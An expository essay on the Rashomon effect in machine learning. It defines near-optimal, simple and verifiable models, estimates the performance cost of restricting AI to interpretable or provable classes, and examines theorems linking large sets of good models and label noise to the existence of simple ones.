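# How often near-optimal simple models exist, and what verifiable AI policies cost in performance

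## What near-optimal, simple and verifiable mean

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a guess about something nobody knows yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Machine learning produces such rules from data. Many of the most successful models are far too large for a person to read. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image recognition, can contain billions of adjustable numbers. Yet for many prediction problems, many different models perform almost equally well, and some of them are short enough to fit on an index card. Some researchers therefore argue that society could restrict AI systems, at least where the stakes are high, to kinds that people can read or check, and lose little performance.

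The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and lending, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black-box model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AI systems to run only as code that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. We can measure how much performance, if any, we would lose under either rule only once terms like "near-optimal" and "simple" have fixed meanings, and researchers have often used them differently.

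### Models, errors and policies

A lender might have records of 10,000 past loans, each with some inputs (income, age, missed payments) and an outcome (repaid or not). A *model* is a function f from the inputs to a predicted outcome. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a model's predictions are. The simplest is the error rate, the share of cases the model gets wrong. A *model class* is the set of all models of some chosen form, such as all decision trees with at most seven leaves. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and its leaves are the endpoints that hold the predictions. Training searches the class for a model with low loss on the records.

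But the lender cares about future borrowers, whose records do not exist yet. The usual way to estimate the error on them is to train on, say, 8,000 of the loans and hold back the other 2,000. Error on the 8,000 is the *training error*, and error on the 2,000 is the *test error*. A model flexible enough to memorise chance patterns in the training records will have a low training error and a much higher test error, which is a sign of *overfitting*.

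A *policy* maps a situation to an action. "Refuse the loan if the predicted chance of default exceeds 20%" is a policy built on a model. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses the word for controllers that act repeatedly, where each action affects the next situation. Both count as policies. For controllers, performance usually means reward earned or goals reached, since there may be no correct answer to compare with at each step.

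### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) observed in *Statistical Modeling* that a class of functions often contains many different ones with about the same lowest error. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness the same incident and report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. For example, a linear regression, which predicts by adding up weighted inputs, can use five inputs chosen from 30 in about 140,000 ways. Generally, many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest squared error while relying on different inputs. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. With decision trees, he found that removing 2 or 3% of the data could produce a quite different tree that was almost exactly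 as accurate.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked with a precise version. Fix a model class, a loss and a tolerance θ of zero or more. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f in the class for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + θ,

where "best" is the model in the class with the lowest loss. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. In a finite class one can simply count; for an infinite class Semenova and her co-authors replace the count with a volume. The definition has stuck: a recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), uses essentially the same one. The tolerance is the user's choice. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a drop of 1–3% in accuracy as typical.

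Suppose the lender's class contains ten models, A to J, with error rates of 20.0, 20.4, 20.9, 21.7, 22.5, 22.8, 23.6, 24.9, 27.0 and 31.0%. Models D and H are small trees, and the other eight are too big to read.

| θ (percentage points) | Highest error allowed | Rashomon set | Rashomon ratio | Small trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | A, B, C | 30% | none |
| 2 | 22.0% | A to D | 40% | D |
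| 3 | 23.0% | A to F | 60% | D |
| 4 | 24.0% | A to G | 70% | D |
| 5 | 25.0% | A to H | 80% | D, H |

At θ = 0 only A counts as near-optimal, and at θ = 11 every model does. A claim that near-optimal simple models exist therefore means little without a stated tolerance. Here, whether one exists depends entirely on whether the lender can accept two percentage points of extra error instead of one. On 100,000 loans, each extra point means 1,000 more mistakes.

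Real data behave similarly. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven types of model on loan data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to 73.8% for a readable additive model. Six of the seven types are near-optimal with a tolerance of two points, but only two are with a tolerance of one. However, the accuracy of each type also varied by roughly two points between test samples, so these data can't support a tolerance as fine as one point.

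Published figures need some care because conventions differ. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, often set the tolerance as a fraction of the best score, so a 5% tolerance on a best error of 20% is one percentage point, not five. Their score also adds a penalty for every leaf to the number of mistakes, so their "near-optimal" trees balance accuracy against size, and the set leans towards small trees from the start. Figures also depend on which data are used to measure the loss. Semenova and colleagues distinguish the empirical Rashomon set, computed on the training records, from the true one, computed on the whole population those records came from. Researchers can inspect only the empirical set, although the true set is the one that matters for future borrowers.

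"Many" can also mean a large number or a large share, and a large number of models can still be a tiny share of the class. Rudin and colleagues display the 1,365 best sparse trees for a well-known data set on criminal reoffending, and they mention sets with hundreds of millions of members. Yet Heile and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which even generous Rashomon sets, with a tolerance of five points, made up about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of the class.

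### Three senses of "simple"

One measure of a model's simplicity is how few *parameters* it has, meaning the numbers that training adjusts. They are easy to count, but the count is a weak guide to simplicity. The rule "answer yes when sin(ax) is positive" has only one parameter, a, yet choosing a suitably lets it reproduce any pattern of yes and no answers on any number of well-placed points.

A model may instead have a *short description*. Rudin in 2018 measured the size of a tree or rule list this way, by counting its logical conditions. The theory of Rashomon sets uses a related idea, that a class of models is simpler when it has fewer members. Identifying one member out of N takes about log₂N bits. There are roughly 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four over 20 yes-or-no inputs, so 63 bits are enough to identify one. A model with a short description can still be opaque. For example,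 a random-number generator is a few lines of code designed to produce output that nobody can predict.

For a judge or a doctor, the most important sense of "simple" is *readable by a person*. Rudin holds that readability has no all-purpose definition, though for tabular data a small number of terms is a fair stand-in, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A readable model can still have many parameters. An additive model, for example, scores each input separately and sums the scores. The score for age might be a curve with dozens of steps, but a reader can look at one curve at a time.

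Whether simple models lose accuracy depends partly on what counts as simple. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly for extremely small models, but deny that there is evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The two statements are consistent because the meaning of "interpretable" varies by field. For photographs, it includes neural networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. This broad meaning makes the second claim easier to satisfy and harder to test. A *simple class* in the stricter sense is a family of models small enough for a person to read in full, which excludes these networks. It covers sparse decision trees, additive models, and scorecards, which award points for each answer and add them up.

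### "Verifiable" needs a property and a budget

A claim that a system is verifiable is incomplete unless it specifies a property and a computing budget. The system is verifiable for that property if someone can prove, within that budget, that the property holds for every input in a stated range.

One example is a three-rule model that Rudin presents, which an algorithm called CORELS made from Florida court data. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. Going through the age groups one by one proves in a minute that a longer record never changes the prediction from arrest to no arrest. Growing older, however, can change it from no arrest to arrest, because a woman with two prior offences gets "no arrest" at 20 and "arrest" at 21, even if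 her record stays the same. Both checks can be done with pencil and paper, but a proof covers only the property someone wrote down, so neither result shows whether the predictions are accurate or just.

The budget matters because the number of possible inputs doubles with each yes-or-no variable. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all. With 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any proof has to use the structure of the model. Testing a million random inputs is useful, but it is not verification in this sense, because a failure may be among the untested inputs.

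For a policy that acts repeatedly, the proof also requires a formal model of the environment. Gross and colleagues give this model to a program called a model checker, which works through the states the policy can reach and calculates, for example, whether the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is below 0.1. The guarantee is exact for the modelled environment, but the proof does not cover a real environment that differs from the model.

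### The cost of restriction and its two parts

The *cost of restriction* is the performance of the best available unrestricted system minus the performance of the best system found in the permitted class. Write P for performance, U for the unrestricted system, S* for the best permitted model that exists and S for the permitted model that someone actually finds. Then

- approximation cost = P(U) − P(S*)
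- search cost = P(S*) − P(S)

and the two add up to the cost of restriction, P(U) − P(S).

Suppose a regulator allows the lender only small trees, which leaves D and H, and suppose the ten error rates stay the same for new borrowers. Model A is right 80.0% of the time, D 78.3% and H 75.1%. If the lender's software finds H and misses D, the restriction lowers accuracy by 4.9 points, of which 1.7 are approximation cost and 3.2 are search cost. Better algorithms or more computing could recover the 3.2 points, but only a different permitted class could recover the other 1.7.

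In practice the parts are hard to separate. Rudin pointed out that when a rule-of-thumb algorithm returns a poor model, the user cannot tell whether the algorithm failed or the class had nothing better to offer. Decision trees are the best-studied case. CART, the standard method since 1984, is greedy: it picks the best-looking question for the top of the tree, then the next, and never revisits a choice. Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in the worst case, but exact solvers can now handle hundreds of thousands of records. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison to that date, on 109 real data sets, and found the optimal trees smaller and more accurate on average. Earlier authors had put the gain over CART at one to two points of accuracy, but they argue that this figure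 makes sense only for a given depth limit. Without a limit, the greedy tree matches the optimal tree's accuracy, and sometimes exceeds it, but stays larger. Greedy search can therefore produce a larger tree instead of a less accurate one, which is still a problem if the restriction was meant to keep the tree readable.

The cost in performance can also be negative. A large class that includes a smaller one always contains a model at least as good as the smaller one's best, but the lender can't tell which model that is and has to choose the one that looks best on 8,000 records. Suppose a large model has a training error of 5% and a test error of 26%, while a small tree has 21% and 22%. Restricting the lender to small trees then lowers the test error by four points, because the small class leaves less room for overfitting. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025)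 gives a real example from Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO), in which a credit scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the test sample. This is one anecdote about one data set, but it shows that whether a restriction helps or hurts performance has to be measured.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument for restriction runs as follows.

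1. Good models are many: for most prediction problems the Rashomon set is large.
2. Simple models are among them.
3. Simple models can be verified.
4. All this carries over to the tasks for which people use AI, including images, language and sequences of decisions.

Conclusion: restricting AI systems to simple or verifiable kinds costs little performance.

The premises come from different writers, whose arguments don't all depend on the same ones. Rudin and colleagues argued in 2024, mainly for noisy tabular data, that there are many good models and many simple ones among them. On verification, they claimed only that simple models are "easier to verify", which is weaker than the third premise. Tegmark and Omohundro, who address AI in general, propose letting AI systems discover algorithms and then having AI re-implement them as code with a proof attached. They expect that the result generally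 won't be a neural network, but their plan doesn't require it to be short enough for a person to read.

The premises also differ in importance. An abundance of good models is evidence that a simple one exists, because theorems link the two, but a simple and accurate model could exist even where good models are rare. So a small Rashomon set weakens the argument without refuting it. The simple-model version does require that a simple good model exist, but even then someone has to find it, which depends on how hard the search is. Each premise is also a claim about what happens *often*. If each held in four out of five cases where the earlier ones held, all four would hold together in only about two out of five cases.

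The oldest dispute is over the second premise. Breiman thought accuracy and simplicity conflict, and called this the "Occam dilemma", after the maxim to prefer the simpler explanation. He advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

Rudin replied to Breiman in 2025 that accuracy and simplicity usually do not conflict, because a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. She limits this claim to noisy problems, where the outcome is partly random even when all the inputs are known. She counts optimised trees and additive models as simple, whereas Breiman probably had linear models and CART trees in mind.

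For his own evidence, Breiman compared single CART trees with random forests. On a diabetes data set, the tree had a test error of 25.3% and the forest 24.2%. On recognising letters of the alphabet, the tree's error was 12.4% and the forest's 3.4%. Rudin rightly objects that CART doesn't find the best tree, so these gaps combine error from imperfect search with error from using only a single tree. If exact search lowers error by a point or two on average, it could plausibly close the diabetes gap but is very unlikely to close the nine-point gap on letters. Most of that gap probably comes from the limits of single trees. This is consistent with Rudin's claim, which is about noisy problems, because letter recognition has little noise and there is rarely doubt about which letter was written.

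## The proof that a large set of good models contains simple ones

Rudin's reply to Breiman depends on a link between its first two premises, namely that where many models are good, some of them should be simple. This link would also be useful in practice, because searching for an accurate simple model can take a lot of computing, and few people will start without some reason to expect success. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, therefore asked whether one can know that such a model exists before looking for it. Their theorems compare a complex class of models with a simple class inside it, for example all decision trees up to depth seven with those up to depth four.

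### When one simple model is good enough

Suppose that at least one simple model belongs to the true Rashomon set of the complex class, though nobody knows which one. Let C be the true error rate of the best complex model, and T the lowest training error that any simple model achieves on the n available records. Let N be the number of simple models. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

C − √((ln N + ln(2/ε)) / 2n) ≤ T ≤ C + θ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n).

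The right-hand side is an upper bound on the lowest training error in the simple class. By assumption, some simple model has a true error of at most C + θ. Its error on the training records may be higher by chance, and the last square root allows for this. The simple model with the lowest training error does at least as well on those records as this one.

The left-hand side limits how much better the simple class can look on the records than it really is. With N models to choose from, one may fit the records by chance. The allowance for this grows only with the logarithm of N.

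The lender from the previous section has 8,000 training records, 100,000 simple models, a best complex error of 20%, a tolerance of two points and ε = 1%. The allowance is 3.2 points on the left and 1.7 on the right, so the best training error in the simple class lies between 16.8% and 23.7%. Adding 3.2 points to the upper limit gives a ceiling of about 26.9% on that model's error for new borrowers.

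The result is usable for quite large simple classes because the allowance for chance fits depends on the logarithm of the class's size. There are about 4.4 × 10²³ trees of depth up to four over 20 yes-or-no inputs, counting trees with the same questions but different leaf answers separately, and the allowance for that class is 6.1 points. For trees up to depth seven it is 16.6 points, which is too loose to be much use to the lender.

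However, the result assumes that a good simple model exists, which is most of what the lender wanted to know. It also concerns the true Rashomon set, so nobody can check it directly. Semenova and her colleagues accept this, but suggest that the possibility of a large Rashomon set may still encourage people to try the simple class.

### Drawing simple models at random

The proof links the assumption to the size of the Rashomon set by treating the simple class as if its models were drawn at random from the complex one. If a share r of the complex models are good, a single draw misses the good ones with probability 1 − r, and m draws all miss with probability about (1 − r)^m, which shrinks quickly as m grows.

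In a 2019 preprint, Semenova and colleagues gave an example with 100,000 complex models, of which 1% are good. A simple class of 526 models drawn at random from these is enough for the two-sided bound to hold with 99% confidence. About 460 draws would include a good model with 99% probability, and the extra draws allow for the chance that the training data are unrepresentative.

The 2022 paper turns the calculation round and asks how large the Rashomon ratio must be for a simple class of a given size. With 1,000 simple models the ratio must be at least 0.53%, with 10,000 it must be 0.053%, and with 100,000 only 0.0053%. (For the last case the 2019 preprint printed a threshold about 100,000 times lower, which was a mistake.)

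These thresholds look easy to meet, but they are for a simple class drawn at random, and nobody builds one that way. Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. They defend it by arguing that random drawing spreads the simple models fairly evenly through the complex class, and that some real simple classes may be spread similarly.

### Packing the set with balls

Their main theorem replaces the lottery with two conditions, closeness and smoothness. It also applies to the empirical Rashomon set.

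Closeness means that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ of it. Distance can be defined in several ways, and for yes-or-no predictions a natural choice is the share of records on which two models disagree. Smoothness means that nearby models have similar losses. If two models are a distance d apart, their losses differ by at most K × d, where K is a fixed number.

The proof starts by choosing as many good complex models as possible that are all more than 2δ apart. Their number is the *packing number* of the Rashomon set, which is the largest number of balls of radius δ that fit without overlapping. By closeness, each chosen model has a simple model within δ. Two chosen models cannot share a simple neighbour, because they would then be at most 2δ apart. So there are at least as many simple models as chosen complex ones, and by smoothness each has about the same loss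 as its complex neighbour. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls, so it guarantees more simple models.

The theorem also limits how much these simple models can overfit. The gap between their training loss and true loss depends on the flexibility of the simple class, measured by how well it can fit random labels, and not on that of the complex class.

The 2019 preprint has a drawing of each condition failing. In the one where closeness fails, the simple models all sit in one part of the complex class and the Rashomon set lies entirely outside it. For example, suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes", and all combinations are equally common. However many good complex models there are, a decision tree that tests at most nine inputs before answering disagrees with the perfect model on half of all cases, because changing an untested input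 always changes the right answer.

In the drawing without smoothness, simple models lie throughout the complex class, but the loss jumps so sharply that a simple model right next to a good one can still be bad. This could happen if the loss measured only a model's worst mistake. Two dosing rules might agree on 9,999 patients out of 10,000, but one might give the last patient a fatal dose.

For ordinary error rates, smoothness is the easier condition to meet. The existence of a simple model requires smoothness only on average, which always holds when the distance between two models is the share of records on which they disagree. For example, two models that disagree on 1% of records can differ in training error by at most one percentage point. Semenova and colleagues require smoothness on every record, which the error rate doesn't satisfy because when two models disagree on a record, one is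 right and the other is wrong.

The published proof skips a small step. A chosen complex model may be at the edge of the Rashomon set, with a loss exactly θ above the best. Its simple neighbour's loss can then be higher by another Kδ, which puts the neighbour outside the set. Packing balls into the smaller set with tolerance θ − Kδ fixes this, but only if Kδ is no larger than θ. The simple models therefore have to be close enough to the complex ones that the extra loss stays within what the user will tolerate.

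In the theorem, closeness and smoothness are enough to guarantee one good simple model, even if the Rashomon set has only one member. The best complex model always belongs to the set. Closeness gives it a simple neighbour, and smoothness limits the neighbour's extra loss to Kδ. A large set only adds more good simple models, which is useful to a lender who also wants the model to be fair or to use certain inputs. A large set makes it more likely that a good simple model exists only when some good complex models have simple neighbours and others don't, because each extra good model is then another chance of having such a neighbour.

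### What the measured ratios can explain

The random-draw theorem does use the size of the set, so one can test it against measurements. Semenova and colleagues estimated Rashomon ratios on 38 public data sets, using depth-seven trees to represent the complex class and a tolerance of five points. They call a ratio large at around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent and small at 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less.

At the highest reported ratio, 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ per cent, the theorem requires about 2 × 10³⁹ randomly drawn simple models. There are only 4.4 × 10²³ trees of depth up to four, and drawing that many models at random would give roughly a one in 800 trillion chance of getting even one good model. Yet on the data sets with large ratios, simple methods scored about as well as complex ones. On these figures, the random-draw theorem can't explain that result.

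The figures are strange because of how they were estimated. The estimates for each split of the data come from 250,000 sampled trees, each with randomly chosen questions and with the answers at its 128 leaves set from the training records. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign yes-or-no answers to 128 leaves, and this procedure produces one of them. Each sampled tree therefore counts for 1/2¹²⁸, or 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, of the trees with the same questions. The estimated ratio is that constant multiplied by the share of sampled trees that were near-optimal, so dividing the ratio by the constant gives the share.

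| Data set | Published ratio (%) | Share of sampled trees that were near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 100% |
| Votes in Congress | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 75% |
| Breast masses on mammograms | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷ | 47% |
| Forged banknotes | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.03% |

On the credit card data, every randomly chosen set of questions gave a near-optimal tree once the answers were fitted to the records. This may be partly because five points is a generous tolerance. If 78% of clients repay and the best model is right 82% of the time, a rule that approves everybody is within four points of the best model, so it is already near-optimal.

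The published ratios are also lower bounds, possibly far below the true values. If no training record reaches a leaf, the leaf's answer doesn't affect the training error, so either answer gives an equally good tree, but the procedure counts only one. With 60 such leaves, it would miss about 10¹⁸ equally good trees for each one it counts. A corrected ratio might therefore meet the random-draw theorem's threshold on some data sets. The theorem still wouldn't apply, because small trees aren't a random sample of deep ones, so the argument has to rely on closeness.

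### Checking closeness

Rudin and colleagues argued in 2024 that closeness is a reasonable assumption for tabular data because small trees can approximate deeper trees, especially if the deeper trees are not deep enough to overfit. They added that boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many trees, are always equivalent to a single deeper tree.

The point about boosted trees is true but doesn't establish closeness to a *simple* class. Replacing a sum of 100 trees of depth three with a single tree may take up to 300 questions in a row, which nobody could read. The general theorems of approximation theory have a similar limitation. Semenova and her co-authors list the result that any function with values between 0 and 1 has an approximation that takes only ten values and is never off by more than 0.05. But the region where the approximation takes one of these values can have any shape, and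 describing it might take thousands of questions. Other results fix the shape of the regions, but they need many more regions as the number of inputs grows, as a later section explains.

A researcher can check more directly whether a simple model does well on a particular data set. This involves training several good complex models, fitting a small tree to imitate each one, and measuring how often each tree disagrees with its model on fresh cases. If a tree disagrees with a near-optimal model on only 1% of cases, its error is at most one percentage point higher than the model's. Imitation is easier than learning from the original records in one respect, because the complex model can label as many new cases as the researcher likes. But failure to find a close imitation is only weak evidence that none exists, since the search may have missed one.

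An exact solver can determine whether a tree of a given size has a training error within the tolerance, either by finding one or by proving that none exists. If it proves that the best seven-leaf tree has a training error four points above that of the best complex model, then no seven-leaf tree agrees with that model on more than 96% of the records. On the FICO loan data, Rudin and colleagues took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with an accuracy of about 72%, compared with 73.8% for their best model.

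All of these checks involve searching for a simple model, which is the work the theorems were meant to help people avoid or justify. An easy test that establishes closeness before the search would be much more useful, but neither the theorems nor Rudin's defence of the assumption provides one.

### What counts as one model

The Rashomon ratio depends on what counts as a separate model. For instance, there are 4.4 × 10²³ trees of depth up to four, but only about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ if one counts just the questions and sets the answers from the data. Switching between these conventions can change the ratio by a factor of tens of thousands, even though the lender's choices are the same.

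Duplicates cause a similar problem. If a linear model uses both age in years and age in days, it can split the weight between them in infinitely many ways without changing its predictions. Neural networks have the problem on a larger scale. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, notes that reordering the k units in a layer gives k! versions of the same function, which is 3,628,800 for ten units.

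The ratio also depends on the choice of inputs. When Semenova and colleagues added columns of random noise to the six most useful inputs of a breast cancer data set, the ratio fell, because the number of possible trees grew while the number of good ones hardly changed. When they added copies of useful inputs to the full data set, the ratio rose. Neither change should affect whether a good simple model exists.

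They also derived an exact formula for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Its Rashomon set is an ellipsoid whose volume depends on the inputs, the penalty and the tolerance θ, but not on the outcomes. The ratio is therefore the same whether the outcomes follow a simple rule, a complicated rule or no rule, so for this class it can't be used to tell whether a sparse model would do well. The volume is also very sensitive to the tolerance. With 30 inputs, halving θ divides the volume by 32,768.

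Semenova and colleagues addressed the problem of duplicates with the *pattern Rashomon ratio*, which treats two models as the same if they give the same predictions on every record in the data set. The ratio is the number of distinct patterns of predictions that good models produce, divided by the number that all models in the class produce. Splitting a weight between two versions of age no longer affects the ratio, nor does reordering the units of a network.

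This fixes the double counting but doesn't make the ratio a good indicator of simplicity. As a class becomes flexible enough to produce every pattern, the pattern ratio approaches a value that again doesn't depend on the outcomes, only on the number of records and the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, that value is 6 × 10⁻²³ for 100 records and about 10⁻²¹⁶ for 1,000. The pattern ratio also doesn't show whether a small tree or a huge network produced a given pattern, which someone looking for a simple model needs to know.

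*In Pursuit of Simplicity* (Semenova, 2024), a dissertation, counts small trees exactly instead of sampling them. The TreeFARMS algorithm lists every sparse tree in the Rashomon set, which gives the ratio's numerator, and a formula gives the denominator, the total number of trees up to the chosen depth. This removes sampling error. Listing the good small trees also shows that they exist, so the ratio then describes only how plentiful they are.

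### When several algorithms score alike

Because the ratio is hard to measure, Semenova and colleagues proposed a practical check: run several different learning algorithms on the same data. If they perform about equally well and don't overfit, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. The reasoning is that very different methods can all find good models more easily when many exist.

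They compared logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms scored within about five points of each other, and their test accuracy was close to their training accuracy.

But the paper also reports that the converse fails. On some data sets, including the banknote data and one for telling handwritten fours from nines, the algorithms all did well even though the ratio was tiny. This makes good scores a less reliable sign of a large ratio, which is a problem because a practitioner has to infer the ratio from the scores. The paper suggests that irrelevant inputs may have made some ratios look artificially small, and that plentiful data can also lead to good results.

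Easy problems are probably another part of the explanation. Two models that are each right at least 99% of the time differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point and disagree on at most 2% of cases. Similar scores on such problems show that the methods tried can easily separate the classes, but a model short enough to read may not be able to.

Similar scores would also be weak evidence of a large set of good models if the algorithms had all found nearly the same model. Semenova and colleagues suggested checking this by counting the records on which each pair of models disagrees. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found clear differences in which inputs the models use. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees but only 2% for logistic regression.

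The 2019 preprint also argues that one can infer a large set of good models from just two, one simple and one complex. If each good model has at least C good variants at the next level of complexity, then after T levels there are at least (C^T − 1)/(C − 1) good models, which is 1,093 for C = 3 and T = 7. This may be a fair way to estimate how many good models there are, but the calculation starts with a good simple model, so it can't help show that one exists.

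The signal has the same limitation when the list of algorithms includes a simple one. If a short scorecard scores as well as a random forest, the lender already has a good simple model and doesn't need to infer anything about ratios. The signal is most useful when the lender has tried only complex methods, or wants a model simpler than any it has tried. Its value in those cases depends on how much more often a search for a simple model succeeds after similar scores than after different ones, which a correlation between scores and estimated ratios doesn't measure.

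### Where the many good models come from

Parikh writes that Semenova and her co-authors found Rashomon ratios above 10% on benchmark data sets, and concludes that simple alternatives are highly probable where ratios are that large. Their 2022 paper doesn't support this figure, since its method could not return a ratio above 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷%. The difference matters because, at a ratio of 10%, 51 models drawn at random would almost certainly include a good one.

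Parikh's classification is more helpful because it distinguishes structural, procedural and statistical causes of multiplicity, which have different implications for whether simple models exist.

Some causes of a large set of good models are structural, such as a loss function with several separate low points or important variables that nobody recorded. More data of the same kind doesn't remove these causes. Some models in the set are duplicates, such as networks that differ only in the order of their units. They compute the same function, so if one is opaque, having many of them doesn't help a lender find a readable model.

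Procedural sources lie in how people train models. Different random starting points or stopping times lead to different results, even when a single best model exists. Parikh also includes deliberate limits on the model class. If a lender permits only small trees and the true pattern is more complicated, many small trees may approximate it about equally badly. They would form a large Rashomon set within the simple class, even though all of them might perform much worse than the best complex model. A large number of near-optimal simple models is therefore not evidence that simplicity sacrifices little performance, unless the tolerance is measured relative to the best model in the larger class.

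Limited data and noise in the outcomes are statistical reasons that many models can seem equally good. Suppose two models have true errors of 20% and 21% and disagree on a tenth of all borrowers. On 2,000 test loans, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a lender can't reliably tell which model is better. On 200,000 loans, the standard error is about 0.07 points, which is small enough to tell them apart. A simple model that seems as good as any other on a small sample may therefore turn out to be measurably worse as the lender collects more records. It is still near-optimal if its true error is within the tolerance.

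## Noise as the reason many models do equally well

Two borrowers may submit identical applications, but one repays while the other loses a job and defaults. No model that uses only the applications can predict both outcomes correctly. Randomness that remains once the inputs are known is called *label noise*. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that label noise explains why so many models do about equally well on data about people, and why simple ones are often among them.

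### From noise to a simpler class

In their explanation, noise raises the variance of the loss, which makes the training error a less reliable guide to the error on new cases. The analyst notices this on held-back data and switches to a simpler class of models, which overfits less. A larger share of the models in that class is near-optimal.

To represent noise, Semenova and colleagues flip each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ, where ρ is less than one half. A model with error rate L on the original outcomes then has error rate (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ. The loss on a single case is either 0 or 1, so its variance is the error rate times the accuracy, which works out as

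variance = (1 − 2ρ)²L(1 − L) + ρ(1 − ρ).

For a model with a true error of 5%, the variance is 0.0475 without flips. At a flip rate of 0.2, the error rises to 23% and the variance to 0.177.

The link from variance to overfitting is a bound. Let |R| be the number of models in the true Rashomon set, n the number of records and σ² the largest variance of the loss among those models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

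true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) ln(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(|R|/δ)).

Suppose that the logarithm is 20 (about 4.9 million good models at 99% confidence) and that no model in the set has a higher variance than the one above. The true error can then exceed the training error by at most the following amounts.

| Records | No flips | Flip rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.69 points | 9.75 points |
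| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 0.27 points |

On 1,000 records, noise raises the upper limit on the gap by about four points. But the limit can rise without the actual gap rising, and nobody can calculate the limit in practice because it depends on the true Rashomon set.

Semenova and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in four data sets and trained CART trees. At a fixed depth, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew with the noise. They then chose the depth by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest and repeating this with different parts. The best depth fell as the noise rose, within a range of roughly two to eight questions. For boosted trees, the number of trees chosen by cross-validation also fell as the noise rose.

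The gap was about one percentage point or less on the three data sets with about 7,000 to 10,500 records, but roughly 10 to 30 points on Monks 1, an artificial puzzle with 124 records.

The final step, from a simpler class to a larger Rashomon ratio, depends mostly on how fast the number of possible models grows with complexity. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 82 trees of depth up to one, 121,682 of depth up to two, 2.2 × 10¹¹ of depth up to three and 4.4 × 10²³ of depth up to four. For the ratio to stay the same between depths three and four, the number of good trees would have to grow about two-trillion-fold. Semenova and colleagues argue that it grows more slowly, because bad trees seldom become good when they are made deeper.

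They measured this on 19 data sets. They used trees of depth one to seven with a tolerance of five points on 14 of them, and linear models with one to four inputs and a tolerance of three points on the other five. The ratios fell as the models became more complex. They also proved the result for fully grown trees. The proof assumes, among other things, that every leaf of every good tree gets at least θn more records right than wrong. At a tolerance of five points, no tree with more than 20 leaves can meet this condition. A full tree of depth five has 32 leaves, so the measurements are the only evidence for full trees of that depth or deeper.

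This step doesn't involve noise. The ratio compares each model with the best one in the same class, so it tends to rise when an analyst moves to a smaller class for any reason, including wanting models short enough to fit on a page.

### What noise does within one class

Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. Semenova and colleagues listed the near-optimal decision trees of depth up to four for 12 data sets as they flipped more of the labels, and the number of these trees rose on average. On most data sets the trees' predictions also differed more from one another, though on FICO's loan data and one other data set they differed about as much as before.

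Noise makes more models near-optimal partly because flipping labels at rate ρ shrinks the difference between any two error rates by the factor 1 − 2ρ. At a flip rate of 0.2, models with errors of 5% and 8% move to 23% and 24.8%. The gap falls from 3 points to 1.8, so the worse model now counts as near-optimal under a two-point tolerance.

Whether that model is good enough depends on where the noise comes from. If a fifth of the outcomes are random, like the lost job, the lender loses only 1.8 points of accuracy by using it. If clerks typed a fifth of the outcomes wrongly, the model still makes three more mistakes per hundred borrowers, but some of them don't show up in the faulty records. Both kinds of noise enlarge the measured Rashomon set, but only real randomness reduces the accuracy lost by restricting the choice of model.

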